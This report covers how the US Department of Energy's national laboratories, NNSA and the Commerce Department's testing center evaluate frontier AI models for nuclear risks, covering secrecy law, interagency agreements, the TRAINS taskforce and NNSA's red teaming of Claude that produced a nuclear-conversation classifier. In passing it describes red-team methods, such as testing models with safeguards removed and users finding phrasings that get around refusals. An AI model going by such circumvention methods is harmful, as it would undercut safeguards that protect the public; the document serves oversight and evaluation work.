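# The US Department of Energy's national laboratories as evaluators of frontier AI

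## The national laboratories, the nuclear security agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing center

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for energy policy, much of the government's physical science and the country's nuclear weapons. It owns 17 national laboratories, three of which design nuclear weapons. In recent years it has also claimed a role in testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, for abilities that bear on national security, such as knowledge that could help someone build a bomb. The Commerce Department has an office with the same general purpose, best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). What each department can do depends on nuclear secrecy law, which favors DOE, and on the voluntary terms under which AI companies open their models to the government, which favor Commerce.

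### Seventeen laboratories, three for weapons

A national laboratory is a large research establishment that the government owns and, in nearly every case, a contractor runs. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* (2024) explains that the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material while drawing on university scientists and industry engineers, so it kept the sites and hired outside organizations to manage them. For example, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley and the company Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, according to the laboratory directors' council (NLDC, 2021). The only exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself.

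DOE defends its use of contractors by saying that they attract leading scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory. It can also replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, and it pays management fees that average less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs. So a physicist who tests an AI model at Lawrence Livermore usually works for a private company, though the government owns the building, the computers and the classified information.

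Each laboratory reports to one of the department's program offices. The Office of Science oversees ten of the 17, and the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories* describes them as ranging from single-purpose Fermilab to Argonne, which works across many fields. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and for stopping their spread. Other offices oversee the remaining four.

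When DOE cites its nuclear expertise, it is referring mainly to three laboratories. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, they can offer an AI company decades of archived scientific data and supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at a scale unmatched elsewhere. Their classified weapons systems are on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. This isolation protects the systems but also makes testing harder, because a commercial model normally runs in its maker's data center, and nobody may send classified questions there. Testers must either use only unclassified questions or have the model brought onto a system that the government has approved for classified information.

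### Restricted Data

Officials classify most US government secrets by judging, under an executive order, that their release would harm national security, but Congress defined nuclear secrets by law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since released. *Subpart A—Introduction*, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, repeats that definition in the rule the Department of Energy (DOE) uses to carry out the Act. In the preamble to *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), DOE describes its authority over Restricted Data as government-wide, so it also binds the Commerce Department.

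People often call such information "born classified". Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic-energy information within the Manhattan Project was secret from birth, and that officials gave little thought to principles for releasing any of it until the war was nearly over. Secrecy is automatic because a workable bomb design is as dangerous in a graduate student's notebook as in a weapons laboratory's safe, and it would be unprotected if it had to wait for an official to classify it. Under DOE's present rule, new information that meets the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides its status.

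The phrase is too strong for private work, though. DOE can classify information that a private person or company produced without any government contract, but only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing, and neither may delegate the decision. DOE must then announce the determination in the Federal Register, but need not reveal the details. *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the eCFR, sets these conditions and also requires the director to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. If a company's model writes out a sound weapon design, the content falls within the statutory definition, but formally classifying it as privately generated information still requires a decision by one of those two officials.

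Under the same rule, officials presume that basic physics and chemistry are open, along with civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. They presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are secret, as are the critical steps in producing the material and the way substances behave under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where that knowledge is useful mainly for weapons. A language model can learn all the open material from textbooks. The worry is that it might also lead a user to secret information, by reasoning or by gathering scattered facts. Language models are good at gathering such facts, and DOE's rules already provide for classification by compilation, in which items that are harmless individually become secret when someone puts them together.

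Secrecy also applies to grading a model's answers. The Department of Energy has a "no comment" policy because people with access to secret information can do damage by commenting on possibly secret material that is already in print. By the same reasoning, a cleared physicist who tells a company that its model answered a weapons question correctly may have confirmed a secret. The company can't easily check the answer itself, either. When the department revised the rule in 2018, the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data was "very small" and consisted of permit holders and firms working on isotope separation.

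Anyone who is to see Restricted Data needs a clearance, which DOE calls an access authorization. The two main kinds are the L, which roughly corresponds to the Confidential and Secret clearances of other agencies, and the Q, which roughly corresponds to Top Secret. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that Secret Restricted Data requires a Q because DOE regards it as more sensitive than other information classified as Secret. Most Restricted Data is Secret, so people who work with it generally need a Q. Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process* describes the steps at one weapons laboratory. The laboratory sends a request to NNSA, a federal agency investigates the applicant, and NNSA makes the decision and tells the laboratory the result but not the reasons. Only US citizens aged 18 or over can apply. To see particular information,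 a clearance holder must also have a need to know it.

The citizenship rule alone excludes many researchers at AI companies, but it is less of a barrier between government agencies. DOE will grant a Q clearance without a new investigation to someone who already holds a Top Secret clearance, if their last investigation is less than five years old. Commerce could get some of its staff cleared for nuclear secrets fairly quickly. It could not quickly bring in people who have spent a career working on weapons, which makes that part of DOE's advantage harder to copy.

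### What testers do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers typically pick a danger, break it down into the knowledge and skills a malicious user would need, and write questions or tasks for each. They run the model on them, often many times, and grade the results against an answer key or by expert judgment. A score alone is weak evidence of danger, so testers also try to measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The best way to measure uplift is still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, is accepting public comments on its draft guidance for evaluating uplift until February 22, 2027.

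For nuclear topics, nearly every stage of that procedure can involve Restricted Data. A question may reveal what weapon designers consider important, and the answer key and the grade may also be secret. Testers without access to this data can still measure whether a model knows the published literature, but they cannot reliably tell a correct design detail from a plausible mistake, which is an important difference to someone trying to build a bomb.

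Red teaming is less scripted. Experts talk to the model as a smuggler or a weapons engineer might, changing their approach when it refuses and following up when it reveals something it shouldn't. An evaluation with fixed questions makes it easy to compare models, but red teaming is better at finding dangerous exchanges that nobody thought to test for. Red teaming also depends much more on who is asking, because a nuclear weapons designer will press on points that a computer scientist would pass over.

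Testers often ask the developer for a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block certain questions or answers. If such a model declines to discuss implosion, the tester learns that the refusal works on that wording, but not what the model knows. Users also find phrasings that get around safeguards, a thief who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can train the refusals away, and anyone can lawfully do the same with an open-weight model. A test without safeguards estimates the worst case, and a second test with them on shows how much protection they add. Only the developer can supply the unguarded version of a closed model, and it has good reason to be careful about who receives it.

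Safety research differs from testing, though the same people sometimes do both. Testers answer a question about a particular model, usually for someone who must soon decide whether to release it or what protections to add, and their results become less useful as newer models replace it. Safety researchers look for methods or explanations that will hold for models in general, such as how to train a system to refuse reliably or how to tell from its internal workings whether it is deceiving its user. A laboratory can be excellent at testing and have little to offer safety research. Knowing what a plutonium pit should look like, for example, helps a great deal in judging a model's answer about one but not much in explaining why the model gave that answer. Some work falls between the two, as when testers turn what they have learned into a filter that the developer can use.

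### The center at Commerce

CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement science and voluntary technical standards for industry. The center began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been justified in the name of national security "for far too long". The center stayed in NIST and continued to test models.

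The center's second renaming followed an order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, telling the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". By early November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies were still applying the order unevenly in December. The order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence for the new term, as *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) points out, so the term's scope did not change. The duties listed on NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match Lutnick's June 2025 list almost line by line, with "SI" in place of "AI".

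Those duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and serving as industry's main government contact for testing commercial models. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Such agreements matter most for closed models, which testers can access before release only with the company's permission. Testers can download open-weight models without an agreement. CAISI has assessed several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and a DOE laboratory could download the same files.

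CAISI writes guidelines, helps industry with voluntary standards and reports its findings, but it has no authority of its own to demand a model or stop a release. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, contrasts this with car safety, where federal officials crash-test vehicles, publish the data and prescribe national standards. AI companies share details of their models voluntarily. The center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, and its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Voluntary agreements last only as long as companies find them useful. Companies may do so because government testers can tell them things about their models that they cannot lawfully learn alone, but in the nuclear field those testers need DOE's resources.

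Lutnick's list gives CAISI the lead only in "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. Its examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear risks. Lutnick also tells the center to coordinate with DOE and other agencies. The list does not specify who leads classified evaluations, so it does not establish that DOE handles the classified work and CAISI the rest. Dangerous knowledge in biology or computer security also does not divide neatly into classified and unclassified. CAISI is industry's "primary" contact but not necessarily its only one, and DOE can approach a company itself.

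DOE has the nuclear secrets, cleared experts and computers, while CAISI has standing agreements with AI developers. The two complement each other if each needs what the other has. Outside the nuclear field, where both can claim expertise, they may run much the same tests, or compete for developers' cooperation and congressional funding.

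## The federal assignment of nuclear and radiological testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed DOE to build tests for AI models. Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan the department's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds" and, as far as the law and the budget allowed, to carry out the plan (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for rigorous, transparent and repeatable testing. At a minimum, the tools had to detect outputs that might pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, since a test that is hard only for current models soon stops being useful. The order allowed DOE to do this work only to guard against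 the threats, and also required it to develop guardrails for models.

This duty was broad, but it did not put DOE in charge of nuclear testing or give it access to any company's model. The order required developers of the largest models, provisionally those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to report their training plans, the protection of their weights and their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. Until NIST published guidance on red teaming, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Nuclear weapons were not on that interim list, so the reports did not at first have to cover the risk for which DOE was building tests.

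### What DOE delivered

The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that DOE had completed its task and was using its testbeds to evaluate models for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. Three months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) added that DOE had used its tools to test models for risks to nuclear security, but it did not name the models or give any results.

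The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes the machines in more detail than the tests. It reports that seven national laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. The department runs testbeds and computing systems for every category of information it handles, including classified data. Laboratory teams use the testbeds for red teaming, and several other agencies have access to them. But many of these systems exist to try out new computer chips, including brain-inspired processors, which has little to do with testing whether a chatbot can explain uranium enrichment. DOE has been building testbeds of this sort for decades. The figure of seven laboratories is therefore good evidence that DOE had somewhere to run sensitive tests, but only weak evidence of how much testing took place there.

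The order also required DOE to set up an office to coordinate AI work across its programs and all 17 laboratories. DOE launched the office in December 2023. *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a slide deck from the department, lists model evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats among the work done under the order.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 but did not cancel everything that agencies had done under it. His replacement order, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, directed White House advisers to identify past actions that conflicted with the new policy and agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind them. Executive Order 14110 no longer required DOE to develop the tools, but DOE could keep using the ones it had unless the review found a conflict.

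### The agreement between the two departments

By then DOE and Commerce had divided the work between themselves. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST took effect on August 22, 2024, when NIST's director signed it. Under the memorandum, DOE intends to lead both classified and unclassified evaluations for radiological and nuclear threats. Commerce intends to lead unclassified evaluations for several other dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber threats, autonomy and loss of control.

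The division is less clear in chemistry and biology, where DOE also intends to "perform" classified and unclassified evaluations before and after a model's release. Commerce leads the unclassified tests, though DOE may run some too, and the agreement names neither department as leader of the classified ones. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), which announced the agreement two months later, lists classified chemical and biological evaluations as a key focus. DOE evidently saw its role as broader than nuclear testing.

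Commerce's other job, which matters at least as much, is to "lead negotiations with AI model companies for model access" on behalf of both departments. In exchange, DOE promised its best effort to meet Commerce's requests for time on supercomputers and cloud testbeds, including classified ones for staff with the necessary clearance and a need to know. DOE would also brief cleared Commerce staff on classified findings. The computing time alone would be useful to a center as small as CAISI, although the agreement provides no money and each department pays its own costs.

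The agreement is not legally binding. It runs for five years, to August 2029, unless the departments end it together or one of them withdraws by giving 30 days' notice. Its authority comes from the statutes governing DOE and NIST, not from Executive Order 14110, so Trump's revocation of the order did not end it. The agreement also does not stop DOE from dealing with a developer directly, as NNSA has done with Anthropic in classified tests of Claude.

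### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden put much the same division into a directive on October 24, 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25. Section 3.3 names CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, as the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. It also gives CAISI the lead in unclassified testing before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, "not including nuclear risk, the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

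That parenthesis is the clearest statement of DOE's position in any of these documents. It excludes nuclear risk from the testing CAISI leads, even when that testing is unclassified. Other agencies were to develop classified testing in their own fields. The memorandum set deadlines for the main tasks.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities | February 21, 2025 |
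| DOE, mainly through NNSA | Seek to be able to run rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
| DOE | Use that capability for initial evaluations of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
| CAISI | Pursue preliminary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models | April 22, 2025 |
| DOE, Homeland Security and CAISI | Plan future classified chemical and biological evaluations | May 22, 2025 |
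| DOE | Send the President a first yearly nuclear and radiological assessment | July 21, 2025 |
| DOE | Start a pilot project able to host classified chemical and biological tests | July 21, 2025 |
| CAISI | Send the President a first yearly report on its safety assessments | July 21, 2025 |

The wording is firmer for NSA, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, which "shall develop" its cyber tests, than for DOE, which "shall seek to develop" its nuclear ones. DOE's instructions are much more detailed, though. NNSA needed facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret information about actual threats. It had to write automated evaluations and keep them up to date, and build an interface through which human experts could red-team a model. It also needed the technical and legal means to move government, open-weight and proprietary models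 into its facilities quickly and securely.

The memorandum gave DOE 30 days to finish an initial evaluation, but the 30 days began only once NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level". Negotiating with the company, copying the weights and getting approval to run them on a classified system could all take months without DOE missing a deadline. The memorandum therefore didn't guarantee that a new model would be tested quickly.

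DOE had to test models largely as it received them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve their performance. An open-weight model that knows little about weapons at release may be more useful to someone who has trained it on a library of technical reports. In its yearly assessment, DOE was to summarize the findings on each model, judge whether the testing methods were adequate, and recommend any corrective action. This could include steps to keep a model from disclosing Restricted Data, so DOE would be applying the Atomic Energy Act as well as measuring risk.

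Although DOE led nuclear and radiological testing, CAISI was to be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending a remedy if any agency found that a model could be used to do significant harm to public safety. Agencies also had to send CAISI their safety test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. But if a DOE nuclear finding is itself Restricted Data, CAISI needs cleared staff to receive it, and the developer may have nobody CAISI can lawfully share it with. CAISI might still be able to send a warning without the classified content, but the company's engineers would find it hard to act on.

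The White House and the Department of Energy (DOE) described the memorandum differently. In October 2024 the White House called it a formal charter for CAISI as the center of the government's approach to testing advanced models. In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), DOE emphasized that it would lead nuclear and radiological testing through NNSA and "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical, biological and other threats. The memorandum did give DOE the lead on nuclear and radiological testing, but DOE somewhat overstated its coordinating role, since it was to share the chemical and biological planning with Homeland Security and CAISI. DOE also listed leading the effort to speed up permits for AI infrastructure as one of its tasks, but Biden had given that job to the office of the White House chief of staff, in coordination with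 DOE.

### What replaced it

NSM-25 is no longer in force. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. NSM-25 had outlasted Executive Order 14110 by more than a year. Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office, so meeting them was up to the Trump administration. The yearly assessments went to the President and would not normally become public.

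In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The administration's reasons for the change did not involve nuclear testing. The new memorandum is mainly about how military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Its public text does not mention the Commerce Department or assign anyone to test commercial models for nuclear risk.

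DOE still has several jobs under it. The department helps plan secure computing facilities and an AI "test range" for national security uses, and it applies AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, its program for AI in science. Together with the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA, it must also form partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, which would give DOE a reason to work with developers without going through CAISI. But their stated aim is to protect the companies' technology from threats such as malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, and that is a different job from testing whether a model can help design a weapon.

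DOE is also not among the agencies that will write standard testing methods for national security AI. That task went to NSA and the Director of National Intelligence in the same month that Executive Order 14409 assigned the classified cyber benchmarks to NSA. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may cover nuclear testing. The public basis for DOE's claim to lead nuclear testing is now the Atomic Energy Act, which the memorandum does not change, and the nonbinding 2024 agreement with Commerce.

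DOE still claims to be "leading the way" in adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and against cyber threats to the power grid. The claim appears on its web page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the administration's new term for AI. An entry on the page headed "AI testbeds" begins "We are building SI testbeds", which suggests that someone has updated the vocabulary of an older text. The page is therefore a poor guide to what DOE has done since June 2026. In August 2026 NIST and DOE's Office of Science announced that they would cooperate under the Genesis Mission on subjects such as biotechnology, quantum science and materials, but their announcement did not mention testing frontier models.

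### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, four weeks after NSM-25, CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate testing across agencies. CAISI chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from DOE, the Defense Department (including NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office), Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency), and the National Institutes of Health.

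The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories that DOE brought to the taskforce: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. They include all three weapons laboratories and several whose main work is open science. This mix fits the taskforce's remit, which covers chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as nuclear and radiological security. Members were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together and to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

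Pacific Northwest sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI, to the taskforce. Baweja told PNNL (2024), the laboratory's news service, that the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before release and identify any risks to the public. Neither role suggests a specialist in nuclear weapons. The laboratories also have people who study AI and its users, and their expertise overlaps more with that of CAISI's own staff.

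When the taskforce began, Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that Trump had promised to repeal the order that created the institute, which left the institute's future in doubt. The taskforce survived the repeal and the institute's change of name, and in May 2026 NIST said it had more than ten member agencies but did not name any new members. Slides from two months earlier, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), list the "current members" as CAISI, Homeland Security with its cybersecurity agency, DOE, the Defense Department, NSA and the National Institutes of Health, which is almost the same as the founding membership. Either several agencies joined that spring or NIST had begun to count them differently.

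The taskforce's joint work is even harder to judge. NIST reports that taskforce members regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations, which implies that they see at least some of the results. But neither NIST's page on the taskforce nor its May 2026 announcement of new agreements with developers identifies a joint test, a model that members examined together or a finding they reached. Some secrecy is inevitable with nuclear tests, and the work may be extensive. The public evidence supports the claim that TRAINS connects DOE's experts to CAISI, but it does not show how often anyone uses that connection.

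### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July between the two presidential memoranda, moved the emphasis toward Commerce. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to do this in partnership with the developers.

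The plan did not repeat NSM-25's exception for nuclear risk. This omission had no immediate legal effect, because a list of recommendations could not amend a presidential memorandum that was still in force. CAISI could also hardly run serious nuclear tests without DOE. The omission mattered more once the memorandum was no longer in force. The public White House documents now in force describe CAISI evaluating models for risks that include nuclear ones, but none assigns nuclear risk to DOE.

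DOE's tasks in the plan are more scattered. With CAISI and the National Security Council, it was to assess what foreign frontier AI projects mean for national security, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes another task, which was to set up secure computing environments at DOE and the National Science Foundation so that researchers could use AI on restricted government data. These environments are much like classified testbeds, but they are meant for research with the data, not for examining the model.

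The plan also called for investment in AI testbeds and for CAISI to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies could share what they had learned about building evaluations, according to the legal summary *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*. These testbeds would let researchers try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings and bring them to market, whereas Biden's order had asked DOE for testbeds to find out whether models were dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* counted nearly two fifths of the plan's recommendations as involving Commerce and warned that the department would struggle to carry them out.

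### How a DOE expert reaches a company's model

None of these directives could compel a company to provide a model for testing. Access came through CAISI's agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The announcement named the UK's AI Safety Institute as a partner in giving the companies feedback. It did not mention DOE, although the agreement that made Commerce the negotiator for both departments had taken effect a week earlier.

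In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, this time explicitly providing for other agencies to be involved. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that evaluators "from across government" may take part in evaluations. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of these involved DOE or how many were classified.

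A weapons physicist at Los Alamos might get access to an unreleased Google model this way. Google provides the model to CAISI under its agreement, perhaps without safeguards, as developers frequently do. CAISI brings in evaluators from other agencies, and the physicist's laboratory already belongs to TRAINS. The physicist can put questions from open literature to the model through whatever secure access CAISI and Google have arranged, but if the questions contain Restricted Data, the model has to run on an approved classified system.

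NIST did not publicly specify whose classified computers the testers would use at that last step, whether a company must allow its weights to leave its own data centers, or who decides that a classified test is necessary. DOE's classified testbeds are an obvious place to test models on nuclear questions, and the 2024 agreement allowed for the possibility that Commerce staff would use them. A developer may still prefer to install its model on a classified system that it helps run, because the weights are among its most valuable secrets.

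Under the announcement, other agencies' evaluators "may" participate, so DOE can be included but has no right to take part in every test. CAISI could evaluate a new model for cyber and biological risks and give the developer its findings before NNSA had tested the model. DOE can avoid depending on CAISI by making its own arrangements with a company, but it then has to persuade the company to support a second government tester, with separate security rules and staff, during the few weeks before a release.

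## NNSA's classified tests of Claude and the nuclear conversation classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, formed a formal partnership with NNSA in February 2024, according to the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. (A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities and risks.) CAISI signed its own agreement with Anthropic six months later, and President Biden's memorandum gave DOE the lead in nuclear testing two months after that. Executive Order 14110 had already directed DOE to build tests for nuclear threats, but DOE did not need an agreement negotiated by Commerce to work with Anthropic. The partnership led to a year of red teaming, whose findings are secret, and then to a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones. Anthropic has published some test results for the classifier.

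### Why Anthropic could not grade the test

Anthropic tests its own models for biological risks but not for nuclear or radiological ones. The Opus 4 card shows how much a company can learn from such tests when it can grade the answers. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic compared that ratio with thresholds from its own threat analysis.

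A nuclear version of this trial would need a rubric containing Restricted Data. Anthropic could not write that rubric, and NNSA could not give it to graders who lacked clearances.

A model's answers could also cause legal trouble. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's output may be Restricted Data even if the model drew only on public sources. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which DOE sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and DOE employees and collected material that was already public. The government accepted that much of the science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it connected concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. The court granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension.

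The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson read the *Progressive* ruling as more or less taking the "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown the information could do harm. They think a developer would be in a weak position if it had publicly warned that its models might soon pose nuclear risks, as Anthropic did in October 2024. They also point out that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

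This reading goes further than DOE's own rule, which requires a formal decision before DOE classifies privately generated information. The *Progressive* ruling also does not bind other courts. But the uncertainty alone would worry a company's lawyers. If Anthropic's engineers pushed Claude as hard as they could for a weapon design and got a good one, they might have created a document they could not lawfully keep on an ordinary server or show to a colleague. If government staff run the same test in a secure environment, the output appears on a system where they are allowed to have it.

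### From red teaming to a list of warning signs

In its August 2025 technical account of the project, Anthropic dates the start of the work to April 2024, not February. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement first and began testing two months later, but the company has not explained the difference.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public in November 2024. Wendin Smith, an NNSA official, told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that represent nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with the security agencies. AI companies were competing for government contracts, and a week earlier Anthropic had launched a partnership with the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had not disclosed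 any findings from the program, which was then a pilot, but intended to share its results with scientific laboratories and other organizations.

NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming Claude models in the secure environment. They then used what they had learned to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.

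That decision made the rest of the project possible, because noticing that somebody is asking about a sensitive subject takes less secret knowledge than judging whether the answer is right. NNSA could tell Anthropic what to look for without fully explaining why it mattered. The classifier built on the list judges whether a conversation looks like an attempt to develop a weapon, without having to judge whether Claude's help would work.

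Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email. Testing it was difficult because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. Anthropic considers this the hardest part of the project.

The two sides agreed to use synthetic, or invented, prompts. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from sample prompts that NNSA provided, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the process.

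No outside firm could easily have supplied NNSA's check, because only people with nuclear expertise can say with authority that a harmless-looking question is worrying or that an alarming one is standard coursework. But if NNSA left a warning sign off the list because it was too secret to share, the classifier was not designed to look for it and the test probably did not include it. The results therefore measure how well the classifier recognizes the dangers that NNSA was willing to describe.

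### The test results

In this preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Anthropic gave only the overall figure, rounded to 96 percent, in its short announcement.

Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but the three percentages are enough to work out the proportions. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier was right about 94.8 percent of those and about all of the others, so:

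0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

This gives *p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 0.73, so roughly 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning and 27 percent benign. Because the published percentages are rounded, the concerning share could be from about 71 to 75 percent.

Anthropic's technical account gives the total number of prompts only as "hundreds", while FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* gives it as more than 300. A set of 300 would contain about 81 benign prompts and about 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11.

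A perfect score on some 80 benign prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that false positives are very rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in 80 tries is (1 − *f*)<sup>80</sup>. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of benign prompts would therefore get a perfect score about 45 percent of the time. The chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3.7 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the test rules out only false-positive rates above that.

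The detection rate is also uncertain: it was 94.8 percent on about 219 concerning prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 91 and 97 percent, which is still good.

The overall accuracy of 96.2 percent is the least informative of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. The same classifier would have scored 97.4 percent if half the prompts had been benign. A classifier that flagged every prompt would be useless, but it would have scored 73 percent on Anthropic's set.

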